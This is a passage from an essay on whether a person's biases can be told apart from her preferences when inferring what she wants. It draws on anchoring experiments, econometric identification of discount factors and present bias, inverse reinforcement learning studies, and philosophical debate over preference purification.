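With s = 10 and h = 17.3, the weight is 100 ÷ 400 = ¼, so she should name $35. She has combined two pieces of evidence, without having any taste for the number or saving any effort.

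If she knows the number is random, she learns nothing about the chocolates from it, so she should give it zero weight and name $20. Any effect of an openly random number is therefore a problem for the information account. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, participants saw a wheel stop at 10 or 65 before they estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 10 estimated 25 per cent, and those who saw 65 estimated 45 per cent. The experimenters had rigged the wheel, but participants were supposed to think it was random.

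Lieder and colleagues suggest that even a number from a wheel might have seemed informative. An experimenter who asks whether the percentage is above or below 65 presumably thinks the answer isn't obvious, which makes numbers near 65 a little more likely. But this inference is reasonable only if the experimenter would have dropped the question had the wheel landed on an implausible number, because a question determined by the wheel alone carries no information about the percentage.

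They also point out that a random number may be more accurate than what people already believe. Attila was defeated in AD 451, but people who had seen no anchor guessed about 954 on average, so the phone numbers usually gave a year closer to the truth. The students couldn't have known this, so it doesn't make their reliance on the numbers rational. Another suggestion is that the number may be the only one people have in mind, and finding a better one takes effort. This is plausible, but it explains the effect by the effort of thinking rather than by any information in the number.

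Some people believe that an arbitrary number means something. In Chapman and Johnson's experiment, a third of participants found their social security numbers informative. Given that belief, their prices may be reasonable. But the belief is false, so they are still making a mistake, and a decomposition of their behaviour into a planner and a reward function should still place that mistake in the planner.

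Researchers can also mistake reasonable trust for a bias. Collins discusses an experiment by Rastogi and colleagues in which online workers predicted whether students would pass a class. The experimenters showed the workers a computer's recommendations and told them it was 85 per cent accurate. In the main part of the experiment it was right only 58 per cent of the time, partly because the experimenters had reversed eight of its 36 recommendations. Many workers followed wrong recommendations, which the experimenters called anchoring bias. Collins objects that it was reasonable to rely on a computer that was supposedly right 85 per cent of the time. The workers' mistakes may therefore have come from the false accuracy figure rather than from a bias in how they used it.

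### Which account the evidence favours

The simplest version of each account predicts what should happen to the anchor's effect when circumstances change:

| Change | Taste | Cost of thinking | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors become costlier | Weaker | Weaker | No change |
| Less time to think | No change | Stronger | No change |
| More uncertainty about the value | No change | Stronger | Stronger |
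| The number is openly random | No change | No change if she still starts there | Disappears |

Higher stakes should shrink the anchor's effect whether a shopper likes the anchor or is saving effort. If she likes the anchor and errors come to matter twice as much to her, her reward becomes −2(a − 20)² − ⅓(a − 80)², and her best price falls from $35 to $28.57. A smaller effect at high stakes therefore wouldn't show that she had been saving effort.

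Experiments on payment are more informative when they also vary what people know. In experiments by Simmons and colleagues, reviewed by Lieder and colleagues, paying people for accuracy increased their adjustments only if they knew which way to adjust. This favours the explanation that people stay near the anchor because thinking takes effort, since extra thought is of little use to someone who doesn't know which way to go. If people instead had a taste for the anchor, they should move away from it whenever errors lose them more money, even if they don't know which way to adjust. If they treated the anchor as a hint, being paid for accuracy would give them no reason to trust it less.

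Time pressure, memory tasks and alcohol all make people adjust less, which again favours the cost account over the simple forms of the other two. Rastogi and colleagues' experiment offers weaker support. Workers with 25 seconds rejected more of the wrong recommendations than those with less time, but Collins notes that the result was barely significant and that the experimenters hadn't registered their analysis in advance. He also doubts that the workers were adjusting, since they may have deferred to the computer unless they saw a clear reason not to.

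*Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* provides stronger evidence on uncertainty, from 11 preregistered experiments with 3,552 adults. The researchers made judgements noisier by showing people larger quantities. People's impressions of a quantity become less precise as it grows, so they would accept a wider range of answers for a picture of 400 dots than for one of 40. Anchors had larger effects on judgements of larger quantities, both when people estimated numbers of dots and when they stated the most they would pay for goods such as hotel rooms and doughnuts.

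The effort of thinking and the information in the anchor can each explain this result. When people are less sure of a value, each step of thought helps them less and a hint helps them more. A simple taste for the anchor can't explain it, because with a squared penalty the best price depends only on what she thinks the chocolates are worth on average, not on how unsure she is.

The experiments also compared relevant anchors with irrelevant ones, and the authors concluded that noise strengthens an anchor's effect but doesn't create it. This counts against the idea that uncertain people will anchor on any number. It fits the information account fairly well, and also a cost account in which people start only from numbers that seem relevant.

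Other studies suggest that people do screen the numbers they hear. Strack and Mussweiler found that an anchor influenced estimates only when it was related in meaning to the quantity, and Pohl found no effect when people considered the anchor implausible. Schley and Weingarten's pooled data showed weaker effects, or none, for random numbers. Information probably explains much of the anchoring in everyday life, where numbers usually have some connection with the question. It can't explain why phone numbers affected estimates of when Attila was defeated, and the effort of thinking is a more plausible explanation there. None of these results is a reason to favour the explanation that people have a taste for the anchor.

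### Can a cost explain everything?

An observer who may choose the cost of each step after seeing the price can explain a wide range of prices. If the shopper names $50, each step must cost her between $15 and $30. If she names $27.50, it must cost between $3.75 and $7.50. If she stays at $80, it must cost more than $30. Choosing her tastes gives the observer even more freedom. If she hears 80 and names $15, the observer can assume that she dislikes being near high numbers.

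Critics of rational models in psychology complain that they are hard to refute, because a researcher who can adjust people's beliefs, goals and costs after the experiment can make almost any behaviour look optimal. Lieder and colleagues' model is open to this criticism because they used anywhere from 5 to 1,000 steps, with average sizes from 0.01 to 488 units, to fit the different experiments. They explain that many small steps can have the same effect as a few large ones, and that the quantities differed greatly in scale. They think much more uniform values might have fitted all the findings, but they didn't show this.

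Fixing the cost in advance makes the account testable. If an experimenter infers from one session that each step costs the shopper $10, the shopper should name $27.50 when errors become twice as costly. If she still names $35, either the account is wrong or something else has changed, and its defenders have to say what. The simplified model also rules out some prices whatever the cost is. After hearing 80, she can stop anywhere on the way down to $20, but she has no reason to go below $20. The UCLA buyers who offered less for a calculator after high numbers may have done so by chance, but if the effect were real, a cost of thinking couldn't explain it.

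The same standard applies to people who call anchoring a bias. If the bias can be any size, it can explain any price, so they too should say beforehand when it will grow or shrink.

Even if the cost account passes such tests, that won't show that the shopper is rational. Suppose her planner takes two steps on an ordinary day, one when she is rushed and three when the stakes are high, but she has no preference about how many it takes. She will name the same prices as a shopper who weighs whether each step is worth taking. The tests can show how she reaches her prices, but not whether she would rather have thought for longer.

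### Is the cost of thinking part of what she wants?

If she dislikes mental effort or has better uses for her time, her reward function should count thinking as a loss. Two steps are then right for her, and urging her to think harder would make her worse off, because a third step would raise her total loss from $35 to $37.50. But she still doesn't want to pay $35 for chocolates that are worth $20 to her. A friend who knows her well could tell her their value straight away, saving her both the $15 error and the $20 of thinking. If she instead had a taste for the anchor, the same advice would deprive her of something she enjoys.

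The cost of a step also combines how long the step takes her and how much she values her time. A $10 step may take ten seconds that she values at $1 each, or twenty seconds that she values at 50 cents each. Her prices would be the same in either case. How much she values her time is part of her reward, but how fast she thinks is a fact about her planner. Timing her could help separate the two, although effort can be unpleasant for reasons other than the time it takes.

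Sometimes what the model counts as a cost is really a limit on what a person can do. When Lieder and colleagues fitted their model to the memory experiment, each step of adjustment cost 0.003 per cent as much as an error for people with nothing to memorise, and 4.58 per cent for people who had to remember eight letters. Remembering eight letters is unlikely to make people value their time about 1,500 times more. More probably, they couldn't do both tasks well, and the model represents this inability as a higher cost. If so, the limit belongs in the planner, and people may regret an answer even though they did the best they could.

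Her friend can help without knowing how much she limits her thinking by choice and how much by necessity. If he mentions $30 before she hears any other number, and she starts from there, she reaches $22.50 in two steps with no extra thought.

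## The case for assuming part of the model and inferring the rest

Researchers who need to know what people want usually assume something about the planner or the reward and estimate the rest from behaviour. The assumption usually rests on what they know from other sources. It is hard to find one that is believable and still strong enough to give an answer.

### Excluding the anchor

The shopper's prices gave an observer one equation with two unknowns, the anchor's weight in her reward and the planner's shift towards the anchor. Suppose he assumes that a random number can't affect her reward. The first unknown is then zero, and two prices are enough to work out the rest. Say she names $35 after hearing 80 and $20 after hearing 20. If V is her valuation and s is the fraction of the distance she moves towards the anchor, then

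(1 − s)V + 80s = 35

(1 − s)V + 20s = 20

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 60s = 15, so s = ¼, and either equation then gives V = 20. The observer concludes that the chocolates are worth $20 to her and that she would have overpaid by $15 after hearing 80.

A third price could show that the formula is wrong, but it couldn't support his assumption, because a shopper who likes to stay near the anchor would name the same prices.

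Economists call this kind of assumption an *exclusion restriction*, because it excludes a variable from one part of a model while letting it affect another. The same restriction can be badly wrong for a different variable. Suppose the numbers are percentages of cocoa, and she likes dark chocolate, so she offers $35 for a box with 80 per cent cocoa and $20 for a box with 20 per cent. If the observer assumes that cocoa can't affect her reward, the same arithmetic as before leads him to conclude that every box is worth $20 to her and that cocoa biases her offers. He then advises her to stop paying extra for dark chocolate.

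To avoid this mistake, he has to know already that people want things like cocoa, not random numbers. This is a *normative assumption*, meaning one about what counts as reward or bias that can't be learned from observation.

### How much the future matters

Economists need similar assumptions to study decisions with delayed effects. In a *dynamic discrete choice model*, a person repeatedly picks one of a few options, and each choice affects her immediate reward and the situation she faces next. In a well-known example by John Rust, Harold Zurcher manages a fleet of buses and decides when to replace each engine. The model multiplies rewards in the next period by a *discount factor*. If the factor is 0.9, a reward in the next period counts for nine tenths as much as the same reward now.

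People's choices alone don't reveal this factor. Suppose Lena is 2.7 times as likely to attend an evening class as to skip it, which means that attending is worth 1 unit more to her under the usual formula for noisy choice. An economist has worked out from her later choices that attending makes her next year better by 2 units. If u is how much she enjoys the class itself and δ is her discount factor, then

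u + 2δ = 1

Two accounts predict the same attendance. If δ = 0.9, then u = −0.8, so she dislikes the class but goes for the future benefit. If δ = 0.1, then u = 0.8, so she enjoys the class and gives little weight to next year.

Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, proved that this difficulty is general. As Abbring and Daljord explain in *Identifying the discount factor in dynamic discrete choice models* (2020), for any discount factor, some set of present rewards fits the choices exactly. Researchers therefore usually fix the factor at a plausible value such as 0.95, or assume a particular formula for the reward.

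Economists have to assume other parts of the model too. Choices reveal only differences in reward between options, so economists commonly set the reward of one option to zero in every situation. No choice data can contradict this assumption, but it can change what the model predicts about a new policy. Economists also assume a particular distribution for the random influences on choice. Norets and Tang showed that if one assumes almost nothing about these influences, the data can't rule out any discount factor between 0 and 1.

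A better approach is to find a change that affects a person's future reward but not her present one. Suppose Lena's certificate becomes more valuable, so that attending is worth 3 units next year instead of 2, while the class itself stays the same. If she becomes 4.5 times as likely to attend as to skip, attending is worth 1.5 units more to her than skipping, up from 1. One extra unit next year has added half a unit today, so δ = 0.5 and u = 0.

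Abbring and Daljord describe several studies that rely on this idea. In one, people insured under Medicare Part D, the American drug insurance scheme, paid 25 per cent of their drug costs once the year's total passed $275, then the full cost between $2,510 and $5,726. Someone who ignores the future would keep buying as before until her total reached $2,510, while someone who looks ahead would cut back sooner if she was close to that figure late in the year. Estimating her discount factor from this requires assuming that a given prescription is worth the same to her whether her total so far is $1,000 or $2,400. But people with higher totals may be sicker and need it more.

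Another study, by Rossi, concerns drivers who collect points for buying petrol and buy it more often as they get close to a reward. If a driver's enjoyment of a full tank doesn't depend on her points, the increase shows how heavily she discounts a distant reward. If she also enjoys watching her points approach the target, the model will overestimate her impatience, because some of the increase comes from that pleasure.

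Even a correct exclusion restriction may leave more than one possible discount factor. In one of Abbring and Daljord's examples, discount factors of 0.34 and 0.95 both fit the same choices. This can happen because next year's value includes what the person expects from later years, so it also depends on the discount factor. Someone who gives little weight to a large difference in future value can therefore make the same choices as someone who gives a lot of weight to a small difference.

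In problems like Zurcher's, only one discount factor remains possible, because replacing the engine resets the mileage to zero, whatever it was before. But the exclusion restriction is doubtful there, since it requires a bus to cost the same to run at two different mileages. Exclusion restrictions are at least testable, because some patterns of choice don't fit any discount factor.

### Present bias

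A single discount factor, δ, can't explain a pattern that Richard Thaler described. People who prefer one apple today to two tomorrow tend to prefer two apples in a year and a day to one apple in a year. Economists often model this with a second number, β, which reduces the weight of everything that isn't immediate. A reward tomorrow then has a weight of βδ, and a reward the day after, βδ². With β = 0.4 and δ very close to 1, two apples tomorrow are worth about 0.8 of an apple today, so a person with these values takes one now. When both options are a year away, β reduces them equally, so the same person prefers two.

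One could put β in the planner and say she wants two apples but gives in to temptation, or put it in the reward and say she really cares more about whatever is immediate. Measuring β is difficult, and even an accurate measurement wouldn't settle which is right.

In 2015, Hanming Fang and Yang Wang proposed using exclusion restrictions to estimate present bias, and applied the idea to women's decisions about mammograms. In *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, Abbring, Daljord and Iskhakov (2025) report that Fang and Wang's main proof was incorrect and incomplete, though they think the model may still be identifiable. They study a person who correctly foresees her own present bias. Without restrictions, any values of β and δ can fit her choices, given the right rewards. Two suitable exclusion restrictions usually leave only a finite number of pairs.

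Their simplest example has three periods. In the second, she has only one future period to consider, so her choices reveal the product βδ but not β or δ separately. In the first, she also considers the third period, which she weights by βδ². Suppose the product is 0.6. If β = 0.75 and δ = 0.8, she weights the third period by 0.48, and if β = ⅔ and δ = 0.9, she weights it by 0.54. An economist with unlimited data could tell these cases apart. In realistic samples the difference is hard to detect, and Abbring and colleagues find that one can estimate the product precisely but β and δ individually only poorly.

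In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Choice Models with Hyperbolic Discounting*, Tsubota (2021) infers unique values for β, δ and the rewards from how choices change over time, and reports that the method performs well in simulations. The method assumes that the person foresees her bias and that her decisions have a final date.

Abbring and colleagues suggest looking more directly for changes of mind. Someone who locks away her savings for no immediate benefit may be protecting them from her own future impatience. This inference still requires an assumption about rewards. A choice between apples today and apples later could reflect tastes that change with the date, for example if she is unusually hungry today.

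### Inferring tastes, beliefs and temptation together

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) assume which kinds of error a person may make, and infer which of them the person does make and how strongly. Their example is someone who smokes every day and wishes he could quit. A model that treats his smoking as what he wants may predict his behaviour very well and still be wrong about what he values.

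In the test case, a walker moves around a small street map with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two doughnut shops. Alice sets off along the shortest route to the café but turns into a doughnut shop on the way. Beth takes a longer route that avoids this shop and reaches the café.

*Hyperbolic discounting* can explain both walks. A reward d steps away has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + kd), where k measures impatience. Suppose k = 1, a doughnut is worth 10 to Alice and a meal at the café is worth 14. At the start, the doughnut shop is 5 steps away and the café 7, so the doughnut's discounted value is 10 ÷ 6 = 1.67 and the meal's is 14 ÷ 8 = 1.75. She heads for the café. When she is one step from the doughnut shop and three from the café, the doughnut's value is 10 ÷ 2 = 5 and the meal's is 14 ÷ 4 = 3.5, so she goes into the doughnut shop. Evans and colleagues call her *naive* because she didn't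 foresee this. Beth has similar tastes but is *sophisticated*, so she expects the temptation and takes a route that avoids the shop.

To infer tastes from a walk, their program considers many possible walkers, who differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience, randomness and foresight. It starts with equal probabilities within set limits. It then calculates how likely each walker would be to take the observed route, and raises the probability of those more likely to take it. Several explanations can remain plausible. For example, Beth may have been avoiding temptation, or she may have been heading for the noodle shop without knowing it was closed.

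In one test, a walker chose doughnuts twice and the café once. A model without temptation treats the café visit as random and assigns her a preference for doughnuts. The program, which allowed for temptation, took account of her long route to the café and gave a 59 per cent probability that she preferred the café. Evans and colleagues asked 50 people, and 54 per cent said she preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so this result is consistent with an even split.

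In two other experiments, people explained the walks. The 120 people in one knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before, and they rated explanations about temptation highest. The 71 people in the other did not have this information and wrote their own explanations. They mentioned mistaken beliefs and simple preferences more often than temptation, and the program's three best explanations for each walk matched theirs.

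This agreement suggests that the program's assumptions resemble the ones people use. It doesn't show that the program or people are right about what a walker wants, and Evans and colleagues say that the field needs a better standard than human judgement. The program is also limited to the errors they built into it. If a walker avoids the doughnut shop because she once quarrelled with its owner, the program can only attribute her choice to temptation, a false belief or chance.

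### Learning the bias from data

By 2019, researchers had methods for handling several biases, including impatience, dislike of risk and false beliefs about how the world works. Shah and colleagues asked whether a program could learn a bias without anyone specifying it in advance.

They knew from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that this was impossible without assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar tasks. This was not enough, since someone who always pursues what she wants behaves just like someone with the opposite wishes who always defeats herself. They therefore tried adding either of two further assumptions. The first was that the observer knows what the person wants in some of the tasks, so the program can learn her planner from those tasks and use it to infer her rewards in the others. The second was that she plans nearly perfectly, so the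 program can start with a perfect planner and adjust the planner and the rewards together.

The experiments used simulated walkers on 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. There were six kinds of walker. One planned perfectly, and the others were naive about temptation, sophisticated about temptation, short-sighted, overconfident about where their steps would take them, or underconfident about it. Each kind also had a noisy version, making twelve in all. Shah and colleagues gave each method 8,000 examples of behaviour. They then computed the best plan for the inferred rewards and measured what share of the maximum true reward it earned.

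The program represented the planner with a neural network that only approximates planning. A comparison method used an exact calculation that assumed near-perfect planning. The table shows the percentage of the possible reward each method earned.

| Method | Average of all 12 walkers | Perfect walker | Noisy walker with no other bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assuming perfect planning | 67.0 | 87.3 | 8.5 |
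| Network, assuming noisy rationality | 79.7 | 73.9 | 90.7 |
| Network, planner learned from tasks with known rewards | 89.5 | 86.9 | 91.4 |
| Network, planner learned from a near-perfect start | 86.4 | 88.5 | 91.3 |
| Network, planner learned from a random start | 2.6 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Exact calculation, assuming near-perfect planning | 71.9 | 98.1 | 8.7 |

When the planner was a network, learning it worked better on average than assuming one. But for the perfect walker, the exact calculation earned 98.1 per cent, while the best learned planner earned less than 89. Shah and colleagues concluded that using an approximate planner lost much more than learning the bias gained, and recommended an approach between learning everything and specifying the bias in advance.

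Learning does better in their full results than this conclusion suggests. The exact calculation was better only when its assumption roughly fitted the walker. Over all twelve walkers it earned 71.9 per cent, well below both learned planners with a sensible start. The experiments also all took place in simple simulated worlds, where the experimenters knew the true rewards.

The network that learned from a random start shows why a program needs such assumptions. It predicted 72 per cent of the perfect walker's moves on new grids, more than any other method, yet the rewards it inferred were almost useless. The exact calculation predicted only 26 per cent of the moves but recovered nearly all the reward. The prediction scores are hard to interpret because several moves were often equally good, but a gap this large means that they are a poor guide to whether a method has correctly inferred the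 walker's rewards.

Shah and colleagues expected better networks to lose less accuracy from approximate planning. But any network would still need an assumption, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies however well a program learns.

### What a known bias leaves open

Skalse and Abate (2025) prove in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that an observer who knows a person's planner exactly, including how she discounts the future, may still be unable to work out what would be best for her.

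They give the example of someone who can buy a gym membership or go home. If she buys it, she can exercise or go home, and if she exercises, she feels the effects afterwards. Clara's rewards below come from this example, and one can construct Dora to match her.

| | Clara | Dora |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | 1 |
| Exercising | −16 | 2 |
| Effects afterwards | 30 | −6 |
| Going home | 0 | 0 |

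Both women give full weight to what happens now, half to the next step and a third to the one after, and neither foresees that her priorities will change. At the start, Clara values buying and exercising at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she buys. Exercising is then worth only −16 + 30/2 = −1 to her, so she goes home. Dora enjoys buying, which is worth 1 to her, so she buys and plans to go home. Once she has the membership, exercising is also worth 2 − 6/2 = −1 to her. If they choose noisily, both women also make each mistake at the same rate, because the differences in value between their options are the same.

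Yet a friend should encourage Clara to exercise and leave Dora alone. If all their rewards count equally, Clara gains 13 by buying a membership and using it, while Dora loses 3.

Skalse and Abate prove that similar pairs exist in nearly every setting with a limited number of steps where a person's actions affect what happens next. Their result covers naive people like Clara, sophisticated people who would skip the membership because they know they won't use it, and resolute people who stick to their original plan. In each case, an observer can know exactly how a person discounts and still be unable to infer what she should do if she weighed the future consistently. The exception is consistent discounting that gives the next reward the same relative weight as she does.

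To tell Clara from Dora, he has to restrict the rewards as well as the planner. For instance, he could assume that exercise makes people feel better afterwards, which would rule out Dora.

### Raters of unknown reliability

Comparing several people can help an observer estimate how reliable each one is. In *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026) consider raters who judge which of two recorded movements is better, such as two attempts by a robot to open a door. A program learns one reward function shared by all the raters and a number for each rater, which the paper calls that rater's trust.

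The probability that a rater prefers movement A to movement B depends only on

trust × (reward of A − reward of B)

A rater with positive trust tends to pick the better movement, one with zero trust picks at random, and one with negative trust tends to pick the worse movement. If trust times the difference between the movements is 1, both could be 1, trust could be ½ and the difference 2, or both could be −1, in which case B is the better movement.

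If the raters' comparisons overlap enough, the data determine how their trusts compare with one another, but the scale and sign of the reward differences remain ambiguous. Hosseini and colleagues fix the scale, which is only a choice of units, by dividing every trust by the largest absolute value among them, so that the largest trust always has size 1.

The sign matters much more, because reversing every reward and every trust leaves the products unchanged. No answers from the raters can therefore show whether the program has learned the right reward or its opposite. Hosseini and colleagues choose between the two by assuming that reliable raters outnumber those who reverse their answers. Their program starts with neutral rewards and equal trust in every rater, so its first step follows the majority. After that, it gives more trust to raters who agree with the majority and treats the others'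 answers as reversed.

In 200 simulations with three reliable raters and one who reversed her answers, the program found the right sign every time. With one reliable rater and three who reversed theirs, it got the sign wrong every time. But even with a reliable majority, it found the right sign in only 36 per cent of runs when it began with large random rewards.

When only one person is observed, there is no majority to show whether she pursues or avoids what she wants, so the observer has to assume that she usually pursues it. A majority also can't correct errors that most people share. If three of four raters prefer whichever movement they see first, their ratings give the program reason to treat this habit as part of the reward and to treat the one rater who ignores the order as unreliable.

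### When the restriction is wrong

The main objection to all these methods is that a wrong restriction can give a wrong answer with great confidence. Suppose Lena's true discount factor is 0.4, so u is 0.2 and she mildly enjoys her evening class. An economist who fixes the factor at 0.95 will calculate that u is −0.9 and conclude that she dislikes the class and goes only for the certificate. He might then suggest that the college post her the certificate without requiring her to attend. His model fits her attendance perfectly, and further data will only make him more confident that u is −0.9.

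Shah and colleagues warn that assuming the wrong bias can have arbitrarily bad results, and cite earlier work by Steinhardt and Evans. In their own simulations, the damage varied greatly. The exact calculation, which assumed near-perfect planning, still earned 96 to 99 per cent of the possible reward for the noiseless naive, sophisticated, overconfident and underconfident walkers. One likely reason is that these walkers usually still reached the best square, and knowing its location is nearly enough to do well on such a grid. With the noisy walker, the same assumption earned only 8.7 per cent, perhaps because the program treated random steps as deliberate. A wrong assumption therefore does little harm if it doesn't change the relevant conclusion, but an observer who doesn't know the true reward can't easily check whether it has.

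A bias can help the observer infer rewards if he knows what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan make this point in the title of a 2019 paper, *Irrationality can help reward inference*, and Alice's walk illustrates it. If she had planned perfectly and gone to the café, the observer would have learned only that it was worth more to her than a doughnut. Because she set off for the café and then gave in, he can infer that it is worth between 13.3 and 20, assuming k = 1 and a doughnut is worth 10. If it were worth less than that, she would have headed for the doughnuts from the start, and if it were worth more, she would have resisted them.

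These limits depend on k. If Alice is much less impatient, with k = 0.1, the same walk implies that the café is worth between 11.3 and 11.8 to her. An observer who wrongly assumed that k = 1 would have ruled out the true value, and her walk would have given him no reason to doubt his assumption.

As a safeguard, the economist can check which conclusions hold under every restriction he finds believable. If he is sure only that Lena's discount factor is between 0.7 and 1, then u is between −0.4 and −1, so he can conclude that she dislikes the class without knowing the exact factor. If he can't rule out factors as low as 0.3, u could be as high as 0.4, and he can't say whether she likes the class without a better restriction or another kind of data.

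## The case that there is no true division to find

Some economists and philosophers doubt that there is a hidden answer to whether Lena enjoys her evening class, or to what the chocolates are really worth to the shopper. They see dividing a person into a planner and a reward function as a way of describing her, and they think that when two descriptions fit equally well, there may be no fact that makes one of them right.

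Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem doesn't establish that there is no true division between bias and preference. A bathroom scale can't show how much of a suitcase's weight is clothes, but the clothes still weigh something. The claim that no division exists needs a separate argument.

### The inner rational agent

In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden criticise a method that the philosopher Daniel Hausman named *preference purification*. When someone's choices conflict, an economist who uses this method blames the conflict on mistakes, works out what the person would have chosen with perfect reasoning, and treats that as what the person wants. Infante and colleagues argue that this pictures a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. In this picture, the inner agent has the reward function and the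 shell produces the bias.

An experiment by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler illustrates the difficulty of separating bias from preference. Some students received a coffee mug and said how much money they would take for it. Others, who had no mug, chose between a mug and various sums. The median valuation was $7.12 in the first group and $3.12 in the second, although everyone could go home with either a mug or money. Already owning the mug is hardly a good reason to value it twice as much, but we can't conclude from that whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

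Someone who believes in purification will answer that the right price is the one a perfect reasoner would name. To test this answer, Infante and colleagues imagine two people. Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit the cafeteria displays more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it. Like Joe, he cares about both, and the facts may not settle how much health the pleasure is worth. If they don't, he still feels drawn to the more prominent food, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by taking it. His choices can therefore depend on the display, just as Joe's do.

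If we insist that a rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to invent a ranking of cake and fruit, and that ranking would tell us very little about Joe.

Leonard Savage, whose theory of bets Mr Smith's case challenged, once purified his own preferences. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million, an 89 per cent chance of $500,000 and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10 per cent chance of $2.5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $500,000. His theory doesn't allow both preferences. He redescribed the gambles as a lottery with 100 tickets, saw that only 11 tickets made any difference, and asked himself whether he would give up a certain $500,000 for ten chances in eleven of winning $2.5 million. He wouldn't, so he reversed his second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. Infante and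 colleagues don't object to his changing his mind, but they see no reason to think his reasoning led to the only correct answer. He could instead have kept his second preference and given up the first.

Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify what Joe wants without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, he prefers the fruit. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *‘On the Econ within’*, answer that Joe's regrets also depend on where he is. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he might have regretted having to eat fruit if he had reached the counter without enough money for cake. If we ask him which of these moments shows his true self, his answer may also depend on where he is. They conclude that we have no general reason to expect stable preferences behind choices like his.

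They also argue that psychologists can explain Joe's choices by describing how the display directs his attention, and that calling one pattern of attention "correct" adds nothing to the explanation. This argument is weaker, because a preference can be real even if an explanation doesn't mention it. A doctor can explain a fever without mentioning that the patient wants to be well.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above*, tries to defend purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how a person reasons, from structural rationality, which concerns whether her attitudes fit together. Beck argues that purification needs only the structural kind, so nobody has to imagine a perfect reasoner inside Joe. This avoids the odd psychology, but we still couldn't work out what a mug is worth to someone from consistency alone, because her attitudes would fit together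 whether she valued it at $3.12 in both situations or at $7.12 in both.

Infante and colleagues suggest two replacements for purification. One is to *regularise* people's choices, which means adjusting them to fit a model without claiming to have found anything hidden. An economist who models unemployment may give every job seeker one home address, although some people have two and others none. Similarly, a doctor choosing a treatment for an unconscious patient may have only the patient's inconsistent answers to a survey. She can construct consistent preferences from them without claiming that the patient held those preferences.

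The other is Sugden's *opportunity criterion*, which values people's freedom to get what they choose and ignores whatever preferences lie behind the choice. By this standard, the shopper should be free to buy the chocolates for $35 and free to refuse them. But the criterion gives little guidance to a friend deciding whether to mention a number before the shopper makes her offer, since the shopper has the same options either way. In *In defense of behavioral welfare economics* (2021), the economist Douglas Bernheim also argues that the approach has limitations, and responds to Sugden's criticisms of the methods it would replace.

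### A stance taken for a purpose

Armstrong reached a similar view through a different argument. A critic had suggested that the simplest decomposition of a person's behaviour might be the right one. Armstrong replied that treating someone as a planner with a reward function is basically an *intentional stance*, which we choose to take, and that the division isn't a natural fact about the world.

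The term "intentional stance" comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Suppose we want to predict a chess computer's next move. We could trace the currents in its circuits or read its program, but it is much easier to assume that it wants to win and will find a good move. This is the intentional stance, and its success at prediction justifies it. Dennett held that beliefs and desires capture real patterns in behaviour, so they are not fictions. But he accepted that two such descriptions of someone could work equally well, with no deeper fact that makes one of them the right one.

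A seller who only wants to predict what a shopper will do can use whichever description of her is easier. Armstrong wants to find out what people want in order to give it to them, and for that purpose it matters which description he uses. The seller can also check his prediction against the next price she names, but a friend who advised her can't tell from any later price whether he served her well. Armstrong added that an observer with unlimited data and computing power would still have to decide how to divide her behaviour. Grüne-Yanoff (2022) makes a related point about economics. He starts from the idea that the right interpretation of "preference" depends on its use, and argues that dispositions to behave in certain ways are not enough for economists who want to separate the attitudes that matter for welfare from those that don't.

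Some divisions are still better than others. Armstrong still calls anchoring a bias and wants to add normative assumptions to rule out the absurd decompositions. But if the division is a stance, those assumptions are decisions that someone has to defend, rather than guesses about a hidden quantity that better instruments might one day measure.

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) reject the common assumption that an AI system serves a person well by maximising the satisfaction of her preferences. They argue that people construct preferences from their reasons and values, which they can't always weigh on a single scale, and that it is unclear what the system should aim for when someone's preferences change or conflict across contexts. They also cite Armstrong and Mindermann's result as a difficulty for programs that try to learn a person's biases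 along with her preferences. They would instead have a system follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected have agreed on.

An assistant of this kind could tell the shopper that the number was random without working out what the chocolates are worth to her. But its standards would probably include not exploiting her mistakes, and to follow that standard it would need some idea of what counts as a mistake.

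### Acting without choosing a division

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to judge what is better for a person directly from her choices, without saying what lies behind them. They describe each choice by the options available and by its *ancillary conditions*, features of the situation that may affect what she does but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. They list exposure to an anchor as an example. Their rule is that

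x is better than y if she never chooses y when x is available

whatever the ancillary conditions. If she sometimes chooses x and sometimes y, neither is better by this rule.

Bernheim and Rangel prove that the rule never ranks options in a circle, so if x is better than y and y is better than z, z can't be better than x. It also never ranks another available option above one she chooses under any of the conditions that count. Any other rule with this second property draws no distinctions that this one doesn't.

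In one example of anchoring, a person divides her income between two goods, and a higher anchor makes her care more about one of them. One bundle counts as better than another only if she would prefer it under both the lowest and the highest anchor. She is like a committee with one member for each anchor, which can recommend a change only if every member agrees.

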